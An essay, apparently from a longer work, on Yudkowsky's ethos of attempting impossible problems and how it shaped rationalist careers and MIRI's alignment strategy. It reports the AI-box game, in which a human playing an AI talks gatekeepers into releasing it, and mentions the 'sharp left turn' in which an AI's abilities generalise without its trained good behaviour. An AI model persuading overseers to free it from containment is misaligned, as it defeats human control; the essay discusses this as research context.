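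Yudkowsky adds that someone who can state exactly why a thing is impossible is often close to a solution. A precise statement may contain an assumption that you can drop. For example, the claim that no boat can sail against the wind because the wind can only push it backwards assumes that a sail works only by being pushed, but a sail set at an angle works more like a wing. A precise statement can also become a proof that there is no solution. For more than two thousand years, people looked for a way to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compasses, and in 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that there was none. Stating the obstacle exactly is useful in both cases, because it can help a researcher decide whether to continue and how.

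In the meantime she has to live with the tension, and Yudkowsky lists several ways people escape it. They may accept a weak solution. They may imagine throwing something enormous at the problem, like the man on an AI mailing list who kept saying that AI would cost a quadrillion dollars, which let him avoid trying to understand intelligence. They may decide that they are bound to win, or treat the attempt as a gamble, so that even if they lose they will know they tried. Yudkowsky likewise distrusted any proposal for safe AI that seemed to need only an ordinary effort.

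The intention to succeed comes last. He thought you could have it without raising your estimate of success at all, and people often do. A goalkeeper facing a penalty knows that most penalties go in. She still dives to save the ball, and she would dive differently if she only wanted the crowd to see her make an effort.

But a goalkeeper only has to keep this up for about a second, while Yudkowsky was asking people to do it for years. He also says that people who believe they will fail won't hold themselves to a high enough standard, so he wants them to expect neither victory nor defeat. Someone who honestly puts her chances at 2 per cent does expect defeat, and he never quite explains how she can keep both that estimate and the high standard.

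The method does not require long hours. For years Yudkowsky thought he lacked perseverance because he couldn't work a fourteen-hour day. He came to think that perseverance also includes not giving up in the first seconds of difficulty, and staying with a hard problem for years even when easier work would bring more reward. Staying with a problem for years came naturally to him, but he still struggled to work long hours.

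### Five games that nobody else saw

Yudkowsky's main example of the method is the AI-box game, which he reports playing five times. In the first game he promised the gatekeeper $10 for keeping him in the box, and the gatekeeper let him out. He also won the second, a $20 bet with a better-known member of the community, who couldn't imagine anything that even a superhuman AI might say to change his mind. People then began to offer him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. After checking that they could afford to lose the money, he played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two.

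He stopped there because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. He had made a desperate effort, and the loss "wrecked" him for that day and the next.

Nobody has been able to check how he won, because the players agreed to keep their conversations secret. He didn't want later sceptics to read a transcript and say they would have answered differently. His only hint was that he had used no clever trick and had done it "the hard way".

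If Yudkowsky's reports are accurate, a single win refutes the claim that no human player could talk a determined gatekeeper round. People did claim this, including one poster on an internet forum who said he could type "No" every few minutes for two hours while reading other websites. Their feeling that it couldn't happen was a bad guide, which is part of what Yudkowsky wanted to show.

The games prove very little else. A player with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent could plausibly win three games in five. The gatekeepers were volunteers, and Yudkowsky thought the first two were sincerely convinced and the last three merely curious. He presumably intended to win all five games, so intent alone doesn't explain why he won three and lost two. Without transcripts, we can't tell whether he won because he intended to, because he is good at arguing, or because the gatekeepers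 enjoyed the game.

Yudkowsky also admits that the game never seemed impossible to him. He reasoned that when someone can't think of an argument that would persuade them, it only means they haven't thought of one yet. The method is for people who see no way to solve their problem, but the solver in his main example didn't feel that way.

### When to give up

Yudkowsky wanted people to use the method rarely. He wrote that most people should stick to the possible and that the advice never to give up is ridiculous. He called knowing when to lose hope an important skill but did not explain how to acquire it.

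It is hard to learn when to give up on a problem that may have no solution. In the discussion of a later essay, a LessWrong reader quoted a Russian saying that it is hard to catch a black cat in a dark room, especially when there is no cat. Suppose a researcher thinks her problem has an even chance of being soluble and that, if it is, she has a one in five chance of solving it within ten years. She works for ten years and gets nowhere. Failure was certain if the problem was insoluble, but 80 per cent likely even if it was soluble. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the problem is soluble has fallen only from 50 per cent to about 44, so she knows little more than before about whether to stop.

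She would learn more from smaller results, such as solving a simplified version of the problem or ruling out an approach for a reason she can state. It would help to decide in advance which results she should have by when, since later she will be tempted to count whatever she has as progress.

Famous cases are a poor guide to the odds. *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, another LessWrong essay, discusses the physicist Enrico Fermi's estimate that a nuclear chain reaction had only a ten per cent chance of working. The essay finds no physical reason for such a low figure, and suggests that Fermi was reacting emotionally and that eminent scientists often feel obliged to be sceptical. That may be true, but we remember Fermi's estimate because the reaction worked. When a scientist dismisses an idea that then comes to nothing, hardly anybody writes about it. To know how often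 persistence succeeds, we would need a list of all the problems that people took on without seeing a solution, including forgotten ones that used up a career. Yudkowsky was also generalising from problems that had grown easier for him, and he had not solved the one he cared about most.

Psychologists call letting go of an unreachable goal "disengagement" and taking up a new one "reengagement". Carsten Wrosch and colleagues argued that disengagement stops failures from accumulating and frees time and energy for something else. *Self-Regulatory Responses to Unattainable Goals*, which summarises their case, adds that people can put that time and energy into a new route to the same end.

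*A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,421 results from 235 studies, most of which used questionnaires that measure how readily people give up or replace goals. People who gave up goals more readily had slightly less distress, with a correlation of −0.12, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The correlation was −0.25 for stress, −0.21 for anxiety and −0.14 for depression. However, these people were no happier, and there was some sign that they functioned worse physically and socially. Taking up new goals was more strongly linked to feeling well, with a correlation of 0.26.

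The results for flexibility may interest Yudkowsky's readers more. People who were generally willing to adjust their goals felt better (0.33) and made more progress towards their goals (0.16). In the three studies that measured persistence, they were also slightly more persistent, so flexibility and perseverance are evidently compatible.

None of this evidence is strong. Only about 36 per cent of the studies followed people over time or ran an experiment, results varied widely, and studies with unwelcome results may have gone unpublished. Riddell and colleagues rate the evidence overall as low to moderate. *Individual differences in goal adjustment* found that people who let go of goals easily had lower self-esteem and less confidence in their abilities, but a survey taken at one moment can't show whether self-doubt leads people to give up or results from it.

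The research also takes as given whether the goal is out of reach, which Yudkowsky's reader doesn't know. In the closest experiment, described in *You have to let go sometimes*, Aspinwall and Richter gave people unsolvable anagrams. Optimists and people with a strong sense of mastery gave up sooner than others, as long as another task was available. Solving anagrams is very different from pursuing a career, but the experiment suggests that hopeful people don't necessarily get stuck, and that someone working on an apparently impossible problem would do well to have a second one available. *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems*, a blog essay on investigating hard questions, advises readers to back away from a problem that seems impossible and try again later, when they will probably end up solving a different one.

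In one of the two studies reported in *Getting trapped in a dead end?*, people with more self-control were less ready to let go of goals they couldn't reach. The discipline that helps someone persevere could also keep her working on a hopeless problem too long. People generally find subgoals easier to drop than the larger goals above them, so it may be easier to abandon a plan than the purpose it serves. Yudkowsky, for example, gave up his open-source project but kept working on AI.

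### Refusing to give a number

In 2008 people asked Yudkowsky how likely it was that humanity would survive, or that he would build a Friendly AI. He said he didn't know how to answer. In his view the chance was not zero, but it depended so heavily on his own choices and on things nobody had thought of yet that any figure would be very unstable.

He had a point, because a person's chance of success depends on how she works, which may depend on what she believes her chance is. But if she carries on, she is still betting on some chance of success, even if she never states it. Suppose that solving the problem would do a hundred times as much good as whatever she could reliably achieve in the same years. If she carries on for the sake of the results, she is acting as though her chance were at least 1 per cent. A donor deciding whether to support her has to estimate the same chance.

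Yudkowsky sometimes did estimate his chances of success afterwards. In the LessWrong question *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, a reader who had seen him and others make that claim asked what the estimate was based on and what would count as success. By 2018 Yudkowsky was writing about the odds he had "started out assigning" to several of his projects, including alignment work.

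He did so in *On Doing the Improbable*, an essay about why other people give up. He had noticed that most of them couldn't get through the first bad months of a project unless they thought it about 70 per cent likely to succeed. They seemed to need roughly ten times the odds he had started with on the Sequences or HPMOR, which would put his own figure around 7 per cent. He thought nobody could honestly arrive at 70 per cent for an ambitious project, so an organiser who wanted people to stay had to mislead them or have extraordinary charisma, and he was tired of cheerleading. After a reader reminded him, he added that paying people a lot to work on an interesting problem also helps.

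In 2008 he told readers to work without faith that they would succeed, but ten years later he reported that most of the people he worked with couldn't do this.

The 70 per cent is his impression, but experiments support the idea that people dislike long odds. *People avoid unlikely opportunities, even when taking the chance costs nothing*, an article from the British Psychological Society, reports seven studies of 2,890 adults by Emily Prinsloo and colleagues. In one, some participants imagined that they could apply for a prestigious award or their dream job by sending in documents they had already prepared. Those told they had a 1 per cent chance were far less likely to say they would apply than those told 99 per cent. But this experiment tested whether people would start, while Yudkowsky was writing about whether they continue. Comparing 1 with 99 per cent also can't show where the threshold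 lies.

One reader asked why someone who isn't driven, isn't getting paid and expects a project to fail should keep working on it. The standard answer is that a 30 per cent chance of something very valuable can be worth more than a 70 per cent chance of something modest. The reader was not satisfied, and imagined Alice telling Bob that her project is enormously important. Bob finds this dubious but can't say why, so he agrees, does no work, and later blames his motivation. If many volunteers are like Bob, their problem is that they never believed the project was important, and an organiser won't solve it by persuading them that the odds of success are better than they think.

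Another reader thought that people draw different conclusions from failure. After failing at a long shot, one person concludes that long shots often fail and that this one was worth trying, while another concludes that he was arrogant to have hoped. The second person has more to lose at the same odds, and telling him to just try won't help much. Someone who attempted more long shots because of the essay reported more failures and several unexpected successes, but said that a failure could spoil their mood for days or weeks.

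Another worry was about honesty. One reader had often wondered whether to tell friends that their projects would probably fail, even though he thought they were right to attempt them. If people can work only while they feel confident, their friends will be tempted to protect that confidence, and a whole community may overestimate its chances.

People can take on improbable projects without deceiving anyone. Product managers at technology companies in the San Francisco Bay Area told one commenter that they couldn't run a project unless they projected near-certainty that it would succeed. So they chose an intermediate objective that was almost certainly achievable, useful in itself, and a step toward the larger, less likely goal.

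In the blog post *Bundle Your Experiments* (2019), an investor proposed judging a batch of attempts together as another solution. He was writing about self-improvement experiments, such as meditation or vitamin D, that each take 10 to 100 hours and have about a 10 per cent chance of a lasting benefit. If they succeed or fail independently, a dozen of them have a 72 per cent chance of at least one success, just above Yudkowsky's threshold, even though a single one looks like a waste of time. About half the experiments on his own list had worked, though he admits that he was more likely to list those that did.

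A batch like this is much harder to assemble when each attempt takes twenty years. A newcomer may get only one serious try at a problem like alignment. A funder can support a hundred researchers and treat them as a batch, but this works only if they fail for different reasons. If they all share a mistaken assumption, or the problem has no solution, they will all fail.

### Practising

One of Yudkowsky's early readers complained that rationality is hard to practise. Someone who wants to run a marathon can get up at six and run ten miles, but there is no obvious equivalent for doing the impossible. The nearest thing in the essays is a rule to try for five minutes before giving up, but Yudkowsky didn't expect much from it on the hardest problems. He thought that AI researchers who spent five minutes trying to make an AI friendly would come up with nothing, because they would only want to be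 able to say they had tried.

Others have turned the essays into exercises. *Hammertime*, a 30-part course published on LessWrong in 2018, devotes its twelfth part, *Yoda Timers 2*, to extraordinary effort. Its author was not sure of ever having made such an effort, and thought this probably meant the answer was no.

*There Is No Try*, a later essay on the EA Forum, has a simpler exercise. For a few weeks, you avoid the word "try" and all its synonyms when you talk or think about yourself. Instead of saying that you are trying to solve a maths problem, you say that you are pursuing one promising line, that you have two more if it leads nowhere, and that you will ask for help if all three fail. The author reports only having found this useful. But the exercise makes people name their next step and, unlike Yudkowsky's essays, gives them a point at which to stop working alone.

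## How readers were drawn in and what careers they chose

Near the end of HPMOR, Yudkowsky gave his readers a problem that looked impossible. In chapter 113, Harry is naked, holding only his wand, and facing Voldemort and 36 of his followers. Yudkowsky called this the readers' final exam and gave them 60 hours to work out how Harry could escape immediate death. deenaik's *hpmor*, a dataset of the novel's chapters, includes the conditions. If nobody posted a workable answer by 12:01 a.m. Pacific time on 3 March 2015, readers would get "a shorter and sadder ending". Harry also had to save himself, because everyone who might have helped him thought he was at a Quidditch match.

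One reader avoided the online discussion so that he could attempt the exam alone, and he thought of two kinds of solution within a minute. Many others pooled their ideas, although Harry himself could expect no help. The novel went on to its longer ending.

The exam combined heroic responsibility with doing the impossible. The ending depended on what readers did, and Harry at first seemed to have nothing that could save him. But Yudkowsky had designed the book so that readers could work things out in advance, and earlier chapters had shown what Harry's magic could do. Solving the exam was good practice in not giving up too soon, but Yudkowsky had made sure there was a solution to find, and alignment researchers have no such assurance.

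Yudkowsky had also urged people to be player characters, which in role-playing games are the characters that players control, unlike the innkeepers and guards in the background. He wrote that to be one, you have to get involved in the plot. He expected that, looking back from a hundred million years in the future, the plot of our time would be the creation of AI or the next great advance in human rationality. He thought that important things get done by whoever turns up, rather than by the people best suited to them. This is encouraging for a newcomer without credentials, but it also implies that nearly everyone she knows is a background character.

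At a 2014 test session for a related exercise, CFAR co-founder Anna Salamon talked about having an "aura of destiny". As Dixon-Luinenburg understood it, participants picture themselves 25 years from now, having saved the world and done many other impressive things, and choose a version of that future self that suits their taste. In 2008 Yudkowsky had wanted people to expect neither victory nor defeat, but this exercise starts by assuming victory. It might help someone who has never considered a large ambition to take one seriously. It might also make failure harder to admit, because giving up the project would mean giving up the imagined future self too.

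### Harry Potter as a prize

In 2019 a group of Russian effective altruists wanted to give printed copies of HPMOR to teenagers at that year's European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the International Mathematical Olympiad planned for Saint Petersburg in 2020. Mikhail Yagudin asked the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for projects meant to improve the distant future, for $28,000 to supply about 650 contestants, or roughly $43 each. The fund's managers recommended the grant, and one of them, Oliver Habryka, explained why in the fund's *April 2019* (2019).

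Habryka noticed that a substantial number of leading people in his community had come to it through HPMOR, including some of that round's grant recipients and grantmakers. He thought the novel was unusually good at showing what it is like to reason scientifically, and he liked that its characters cared about humanity's long-term future and acted on it. He thought Olympiad contestants were an ideal audience because they are very able and young enough to change direction. He knew little about Yagudin's team and called this the weakest part of the case.

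A critic on the EA Forum objected that the grant felt right to the people making it but lacked evidence. The critic argued that the novel contains little about effective altruism, that other books on the subject are far cheaper, and that a link to a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer would be free. The critic added that olympiad medallists can presumably reason well already, and thought a newcomer who read about the grant would lose faith in a movement that claims to rely on careful analysis.

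Several people replied that the choice of book was not really open, because some of the olympiad organisers had read HPMOR and were happy to give it as a prize, but would probably have seen a book about effective altruism as recruitment. Habryka said that recruiting school pupils would be wrong in any case. He wanted them to think better and to think about the long term, and another commenter added that it would be fine if they then concluded that effective altruism had major flaws. But the organisers were right to be wary, because the gift did involve some recruitment. Habryka also hoped that it would change the course of the pupils' lives, and Yagudin planned to add a leaflet about effective altruism and rationality.

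The critic had a better point about evidence. Habryka had noticed the people who read the novel and then joined the field, but he didn't know how many equally able people among its hundreds of thousands of readers enjoyed it and carried on with their lives. Even following up all 650 contestants might not have shown whether the novel drew people into the field. If one contestant in 200 would have gone into AI safety anyway and the novel doubled that proportion, six or seven of the 650 would have joined instead of about three, a difference that could easily be luck.

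A private donor paid for the books before the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had to approve the fund's grants, reached a decision. Habryka's announcement, *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decision* (2019), still includes the books in its total of $923,150, but the fund's later record leaves them out.

The argument resumed about six years later, when the organiser of a separate Russian edition asked for advice. His group had printed 21,000 crowdfunded copies and, since December 2022, had been sending them to olympiad winners who asked for them. He could now email 1,500 of these students and former students, including more than 60 medallists from the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. So far he had sent only one email, about a fellowship, to some of those still at school, and a couple of them had won places.

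He believed that almost everyone of Russian origin in AI safety had got into it because of HPMOR. One mathematics medallist, who had come to the field partly through reading the novel ten years earlier, supported him. Another medallist saw no value in giving it to potential researchers and doubted that olympiad winners were such a useful audience.

### A vow at fourteen

Nate Soares, in *On saving the world*, traces his ambition to a time long before he had read anything by Yudkowsky. He grew up in a Catholic family in a village of about 1,200 people. On his eighth birthday he asked his priest how he could do something for God, and he thinks he gave away a chunk of his allowance. The adults made a fuss of him, which confused him because they believed the creator of the universe had told them what to do, yet they were content to sing hymns once a week.

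At fourteen he learned how the US government works. He had assumed that very clever people had designed it with great care and were keeping it in order, and he was appalled that he could think of a dozen improvements himself. He decided then to save the world, though he thought he was far more likely to struggle for decades and end up bitter than to succeed. His attitude was roughly that of the essays Yudkowsky wrote several years later, in October 2008.

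Soares spent most of the next decade designing a better system of government. He went to college in Washington to study politics and soon switched to economics. He tried three technology startups, took a job at Google, and in the evenings worked on a website that taught clear thinking and a book about small political reforms. While researching for the website, he kept finding articles on LessWrong that made his points better than he had.

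He says he took an embarrassingly long time to read the rest of the Sequences. When he finally understood the argument about an intelligence explosion, it was like "getting ten years worth of wind knocked out of me". He was upset less by the danger than by realizing he had never asked whether government was the best thing to work on. He didn't want to repeat that mistake by seizing on the second big problem he came across. Because he had learned about AI risk from Yudkowsky, he assumed he was biased towards Yudkowsky's view. He spent many months reading before he came to agree with MIRI in July 2013.

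Then he taught himself logic and decision theory from textbooks. He found this easy and joyful after years of explaining his ideas to people who got stuck several steps before the interesting part. He was also terrified that he had started too late to do research and could only help by donating part of his salary. MIRI hired him in 2014 and made him executive director the following year.

Soares already wanted to save the world before he read the Sequences, and he says that his passion was "merely redirected". The Sequences persuaded him to change his cause and led him to people who shared the new one. He warns that his account makes his life sound more intense than it was. Most of his friends knew nothing about his plans, and he only briefly mentions a year in which he burned out and abandoned those plans.

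### A million people trying

Soares ends by arguing that if one person's chance of saving the world is one in a million, "then there had better be a million people ...".

Suppose that a million people each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of success. The probability that they all fail is 0.999999 to the millionth power, or about 37 per cent, so there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. With three million people, that chance would be 95 per cent. With 1,100, roughly the size of the AI safety field in 2025, it would be about 0.1 per cent.

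If a million people try to save the world, each of them will almost certainly fail. Even if one succeeds, her success makes the difference only if everyone else has failed, so her chance of making the difference is about one in 2.7 million. One of Soares's first readers still found this comforting. Saving the world had never seemed like a coherent goal to this reader, who couldn't see where to start, but sharing the task with a million others made it seem more manageable and less frightening.

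As with a funder's batch of researchers, the figure of 63 per cent holds only if people fail for different reasons, and those who came to a problem through the same essays are likely to share some of their mistakes. Suppose all million people adopt one approach, which has a 10 per cent chance of being sound. If it is sound, each person has a one in 100,000 chance of success, and if it isn't, they all fail. Each person's overall chance is still one in a million, but the group's chance of at least one success falls from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent, and another million people following the same approach would add almost nothing to it.

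If the million instead split into ten equal camps with unrelated approaches, each again with a 10 per cent chance of being sound, the group's chance rises to about 48 per cent. The newcomers who help most are therefore those who disagree with the others for good reasons, and Soares was right to worry that he had picked up Yudkowsky's views along with his subject.

The calculation also ignores how the million people affect each other's chances. They compete for the same grants and supervisors, which lowers each person's chance. They also read each other's work, so one person's failure can save the next from repeating it. A field that learned from its failures could do much better than a million people working separately.

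Earlier in the essay, Soares makes a slightly different argument. He imagines a one-in-a-million person who can succeed but never tries, because she gives up like everyone else. Only she can succeed, and nobody knows who she is. If all million people tried, success would be certain, but finding her would take a million careers. Suppose instead that everyone did a month's trial that wrongly rejected one suitable person in ten and passed one unsuitable person in a hundred. About 10,000 people would remain, with a 90 per cent chance that she was among them. If Soares is right that such a person exists, most people who feel called to try should make a serious attempt and then stop.

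Both versions assume that a failed attempt does no harm. If each attempt had a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, a million attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one. The reader who liked the idea of a million helpers still feared idealism for this reason. As a child, they had thought that communism ought to work, and they would probably have devoted their life to it if born early enough. Small, gradual improvements seemed to them less likely to get a lot of people killed.

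### What Alex Turner regretted

Alex Turner, who became a research scientist at Google DeepMind, got into AI risk through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR). He wasn't a regular reader at the time, but he has a "slightly addictive personality" and became absorbed in it. He thinks HPMOR may be the best way to make someone want to read the Sequences, which can seem opaque at first. When his younger brother was about to start college, Turner gave him a custom-printed set of the novel.

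Turner began a doctorate in computer science in Oregon in 2016 and turned to alignment two years later. He decided he would rather let the university expel him than miss a summer internship in AI safety at Berkeley. That decision gave him the courage to look for a new supervisor who would let him work on the subject.

Turner worked on how to make an AI pursue a goal without disrupting everything else. His method penalizes the AI for actions that change its ability to achieve other goals, so a machine that makes paperclips should stop at a few thousand rather than take over the world's steel supply. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund recommended a $30,000 grant so that he could spend less time teaching. Habryka doubted that the method would bring much progress on the central problems, and relied on more hopeful colleagues. He was more impressed that Turner had started looking for solutions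 long before mastering all the mathematics that people said he needed.

When Turner finished his doctorate in 2022, he remembered those years differently and thought he had spent far too much of them catching up. He had felt obliged to learn as much mathematics and physics as Yudkowsky and other established researchers knew. Topology and analysis gave him an obvious next thing to learn, and without them he would have felt lost. When a friend suggested in 2019 that he put together a picture of the whole alignment problem, he didn't feel ready and kept proving theorems in the area he already knew. By 2022 he considered his own method pointless for aligning very capable AI.

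He also regretted how much he had worried about looking foolish. When someone he admired wrote something confusing, he used to assume he had misread it. He tested his new attitude that spring, when his colleague Quintin Pope showed him a theory of how human values form and what this might imply for AI. Turner gave it a 5 per cent chance of leading fairly quickly to a solution and a 95 per cent chance of leaving him looking a little silly. He began to promote it at once instead of filling in the gaps first, as he would have done in the past. He later gave up hope of a quick solution but still thought the theory had merit.

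Turner wished he had expected more of himself, but he did not regret attempting the impossible. His account is a warning that someone can commit to a problem nobody knows how to solve and then spend years on related problems that can be solved.

But things had gone well for Turner, who had a research post waiting in Berkeley and two papers that a leading machine learning conference had singled out. Someone who skipped the mathematics, trusted his own judgment and made no progress would probably draw up a different list. One reader with a doctorate said that when he was starting out and a paper confused him, the mistake was usually his own. He also thought Turner had done well to build some credibility before risking it on a speculative idea.

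### The case for sidekicks

For several years, Dixon-Luinenburg's motto was *tsuyoku naritai*, Japanese for "I want to become stronger." But she wasn't ambitious, and she found it hard to want to be anything other than a nurse. Members of the rationalist community tried to change her. She liked to please people, and it hurt to hear that she wasn't good enough as she was and owed it to the world to become more ambitious and strategic. She thought about leaving the community. She imagined that if she stayed in Ottawa and worked as a nurse for forty years, she would have what she needed emotionally and nobody would try to turn her into someone else.

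Dixon-Luinenburg was stuck at first in the "aura of destiny" session because she didn't want to be at the centre of events. Another participant suggested Samwise, who helps Frodo complete his quest in *The Lord of the Rings*, and she recognised herself immediately. In the essay she wrote afterwards, she promised her loyalty to anyone who could convince her that a project was valuable and that they were the right person to carry it out. She had found such a person by the time she published the essay on LessWrong.

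Dixon-Luinenburg argued that wanting to be a sidekick comes from temperament, and that people wrongly blamed it on a lack of confidence. Many readers agreed. One woman said that becoming the hero would be a personal tragedy for her, even if it was a triumph for the world. Dixon-Luinenburg also thought that the people trying to save the world needed talented helpers more than they needed more heroes, and that the community's constant talk of heroes was driving those helpers away.

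Yudkowsky apologised in the comments for any part he had played in making people focus too much on heroes. He wrote that every hero needs a lot of people who aren't heroes. He wanted to show that he valued these people but didn't feel entitled to, since he had not made the same sacrifices, though he also wondered whether they felt they were making a sacrifice.

Another commenter asked whether you would want Frodo or Samwise if only one person in the Shire cared about destroying the ring. Frodo would probably set out alone, while Samwise would look for someone to follow and might settle for a lesser mission. Isolated people therefore need to be heroes, but a healthy community does better with a few effective heroes and plenty of support. This may be why Yudkowsky wrote for people like Frodo in 2008, when he had few colleagues.

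Dixon-Luinenburg didn't recognise the isolation, because she had grown up in a sensible family and worked in a place where cooperation was normal. She sometimes wished she could drag rationalists to her intensive care unit, where nurses worked together even when they disliked each other.

A sidekick can take heroic responsibility. One of Dixon-Luinenburg's friends pointed out that Samwise stands up to Frodo and keeps the mission going when Frodo is ruining it, so his loyalty isn't blind. He feels responsible for whether the ring gets destroyed but doesn't want to be in charge. The people who pressed Dixon-Luinenburg to become ambitious had confused responsibility for a result with leadership.

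Support work can also be the better use of a career. If an organiser takes over enough administration to give each of ten researchers four extra hours in a forty-hour week, she has added the equivalent of one researcher. She would have to be better than the average member of the group to achieve more by doing research herself. How much say she has depends on the job. One reader distinguished a second in command, who can take over when the leader is away, from an assistant, who can't. Both risk more on another person's judgment than a researcher working alone does, and some critics worry that self-described heroes exploit their helpers.

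### How many careers did it change?

Personal accounts cannot show how many careers the ethos changed. People who stayed in the field and did well are the most likely to tell their stories, and others in the field are the most likely to pass them on. The people telling these stories also can't be sure what they would have done otherwise. Soares, for example, was already looking for a way to save the world, and Turner might have found AI risk by another route. Dixon-Luinenburg liked the community's ideas, but its hero worship nearly drove her out.

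Readers who never changed their careers rarely write about it. Sheon Han's 2024 *Asterisk* essay, *Rat Traps*, is an exception. Han discovered the Sequences in 2015 and found a mixture of science and the humanities that literary magazines didn't offer. He followed several rationalist blogs but never joined LessWrong or felt any need to attend a meetup. His interest faded as the blogs began to repeat each other. He suspects that Yudkowsky's manner may still work on people who find him at an impressionable age. It is unclear whether readers like Han outnumber those like Soares by two to one or by a hundred to one.

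The ethos is also hard to separate from the argument about AI. A person who becomes convinced that a machine may kill everyone has a strong reason to change jobs, even if she has never heard of heroic responsibility. She may also need friends and money. Habryka credited CFAR's workshops with turning many passive readers into people with close ties to others in the field. The grants he helped award in 2019 gave several of them time to study or do independent research, including $10,000 for someone who wanted to learn about AI safety before starting a doctorate.

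### Advice for people who want to help

Around the end of 2011, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, wrote *So You Want to Save the World* for readers who had decided to act. He said the job was for "mathematicians, computer scientists, and philosophers" rather than superheroes. He thought most people would do best to earn money and donate it to his own organisation or to the Future of Humanity Institute. Two years later, Soares dreaded having to do this, though he would have accepted it.

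Muehlhauser listed nearly thirty open problems for capable researchers. Some concerned the design of a safe AI, such as how a machine that rewrites its own way of making decisions can verify that the new version will still serve its goals. Others concerned what goals to give it, or strategy, such as how to prevent an arms race. He admitted that he had probably stated all of them badly and that part of the work was figuring out exactly what the problems were. He didn't know whether researchers should start at once or first spend seven years raising money and attracting talent. The essay now opens with a warning that it is very out of date.

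Newcomers later had more organised routes into the field. *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* describes its writer's time at SERI MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring researchers with mentors. He had applied to whichever mentors might accept him, so he wasn't very excited about the work. He also spent time on his weakness in mathematics instead of building on his strength in engineering, and he got little done. Turner had made a similar mistake with his topology textbooks. The writer then chose mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside neural networks, because it was the only research that seemed both open to a beginner and useful even if alignment proved fairly hard. That didn't go especially well either, but he still thinks he chose sensibly given what he knew.

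Soares would probably have told him to choose differently. In 2023 he advised people to look for places where everyone seemed to be dropping the ball, and where part of them felt they could obviously do better. He expected little from people who compared research proposals and picked the one with the best arguments. His first example was Devansh, who had heard that Yudkowsky's lack of stamina limited his research. Devansh contributed as a sidekick, by asking what needed to be done. He thought of several medical tests that nobody had run, and asked Soares whether he was an idiot. Soares agreed that he was and offered to pay for the tests, which he thought were worth trying although he was not particularly hopeful.

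Soares wanted people to pick an idea where they could see no obstacle, not one they felt sure would succeed, so that they would either succeed or learn exactly why it failed. He admired Turner and Pope for approaching alignment this way, although he thought their theory was basically unworkable.

Soares's advice relies on people's shock that a problem is being neglected, and that feeling could easily mislead them. In an early reply in the LessWrong discussion *Help I want to do good*, a commenter recommends that someone who hopes to save the world with a few friends ask why other people aren't already saving it, because his idea of how the world works is almost certainly incomplete or unrealistic. Soares had asked himself the same question since he was a boy and concluded that hardly anyone was trying. Both answers are sometimes right, and a newcomer can't tell which applies from how shocked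 she feels. Some of those who welcomed Soares's advice were shocked that nobody was dealing with new vegans' nutrition, and others that so few people were working on human genetic enhancement.

A LessWrong moderator who liked the advice wondered how to account for all the neglected ideas that had come to nothing. A co-founder of a support organisation for newcomers, who had talked to many of them, supported the advice. She said that most were too ready to defer to authority, and that they often needed only a short conversation about how young the field was before they would trust their own ideas. Her point was more obviously true when few people were competing for places. A fellowship that takes fewer than 3 per cent of applicants may now reject even very bold ones.

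Soares also told people not to worry if they saw nothing they could do better. They could do something else they were enthusiastic about, watch for a chance to help, and be in a good position to take it. He admitted that he didn't see any way to make a big difference himself at the time.

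## How the ethos shaped alignment research and strategy

When Soares joined MIRI in 2014, the institute hoped to save the world with mathematics. He is now its president, has given up on the technical approach, and wants governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Yudkowsky's essays help explain MIRI's change of position, as do its beliefs about how AI will develop, and it is often hard to tell which mattered more.

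### Starting with the hardest part

In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* Yudkowsky told readers to be very suspicious of anyone whose solution to Friendly AI seemed to need only an ordinary effort. People kept bringing him such solutions, such as building a community of AIs that would be safe as a whole even if nobody could trust any single member, or giving the AI one simple instruction. Explaining what was wrong with each idea would have taken a long time, so he fell back on the general rule that a plan that doesn't do anything impossible must have missed the problem, because making an AI friendly is impossible in his sense.

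The rule saves time, but it is a poor test of any particular idea. For example, scurvy killed sailors for centuries, and the cure was as simple as lemon juice.

By 2013 Yudkowsky was using the same suspicion to decide what to work on. In the LessWrong thread *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, he argued that you should attack the hardest part of the problem you know about, because nobody else will, and not count on someone else to perform a miracle. He was willing to call this "heroic epistemology", though he thought it was simply correct reasoning in his circumstances. He expected success to come from a direction nobody had foreseen rather than from his current plan as written, and thought that only people who had stayed with the problem would be able to notice it.

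Yudkowsky's opponent in the thread was Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI. Yudkowsky imagined the two of them arguing after humanity had survived. Shulman would point out that the winning idea was X, not Y, which Yudkowsky had been promoting and Shulman had rightly called hopeless. Yudkowsky would answer that he would never have discovered X if he had taken Shulman's advice and left the problem alone. This may be true of people who succeed, but the same argument would excuse almost any bad plan in advance, and people who work on a problem for decades without finding X could also have made it at the start.

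Shulman asked Yudkowsky whether, if it were 1960, he would rather have ten clever people trying to build a Friendly AI for the next twenty years, or a billion dollars, a large movement and several research teams that started work in 1990. The ten would have finished long before anyone trained a large neural network, and could hardly have known what kind of AI they had to make safe. Yudkowsky replied that he would rather have both, which was why he had diverted some of MIRI's resources to getting CFAR started. Shulman thought MIRI had reduced the risk of extinction and was worth funding, but that its chance of making the decisive difference was below 10 per cent.

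Soares applied the hard-part-first approach to the whole field in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). The hard bit he had in mind is the "sharp left turn", a point at which he expects an AI's abilities to start working far outside the situations it was trained on, without the good behaviour it learned in training. He compares this to evolution, which gave people a sex drive that worked well for passing on their genes until they became clever enough to invent contraception.

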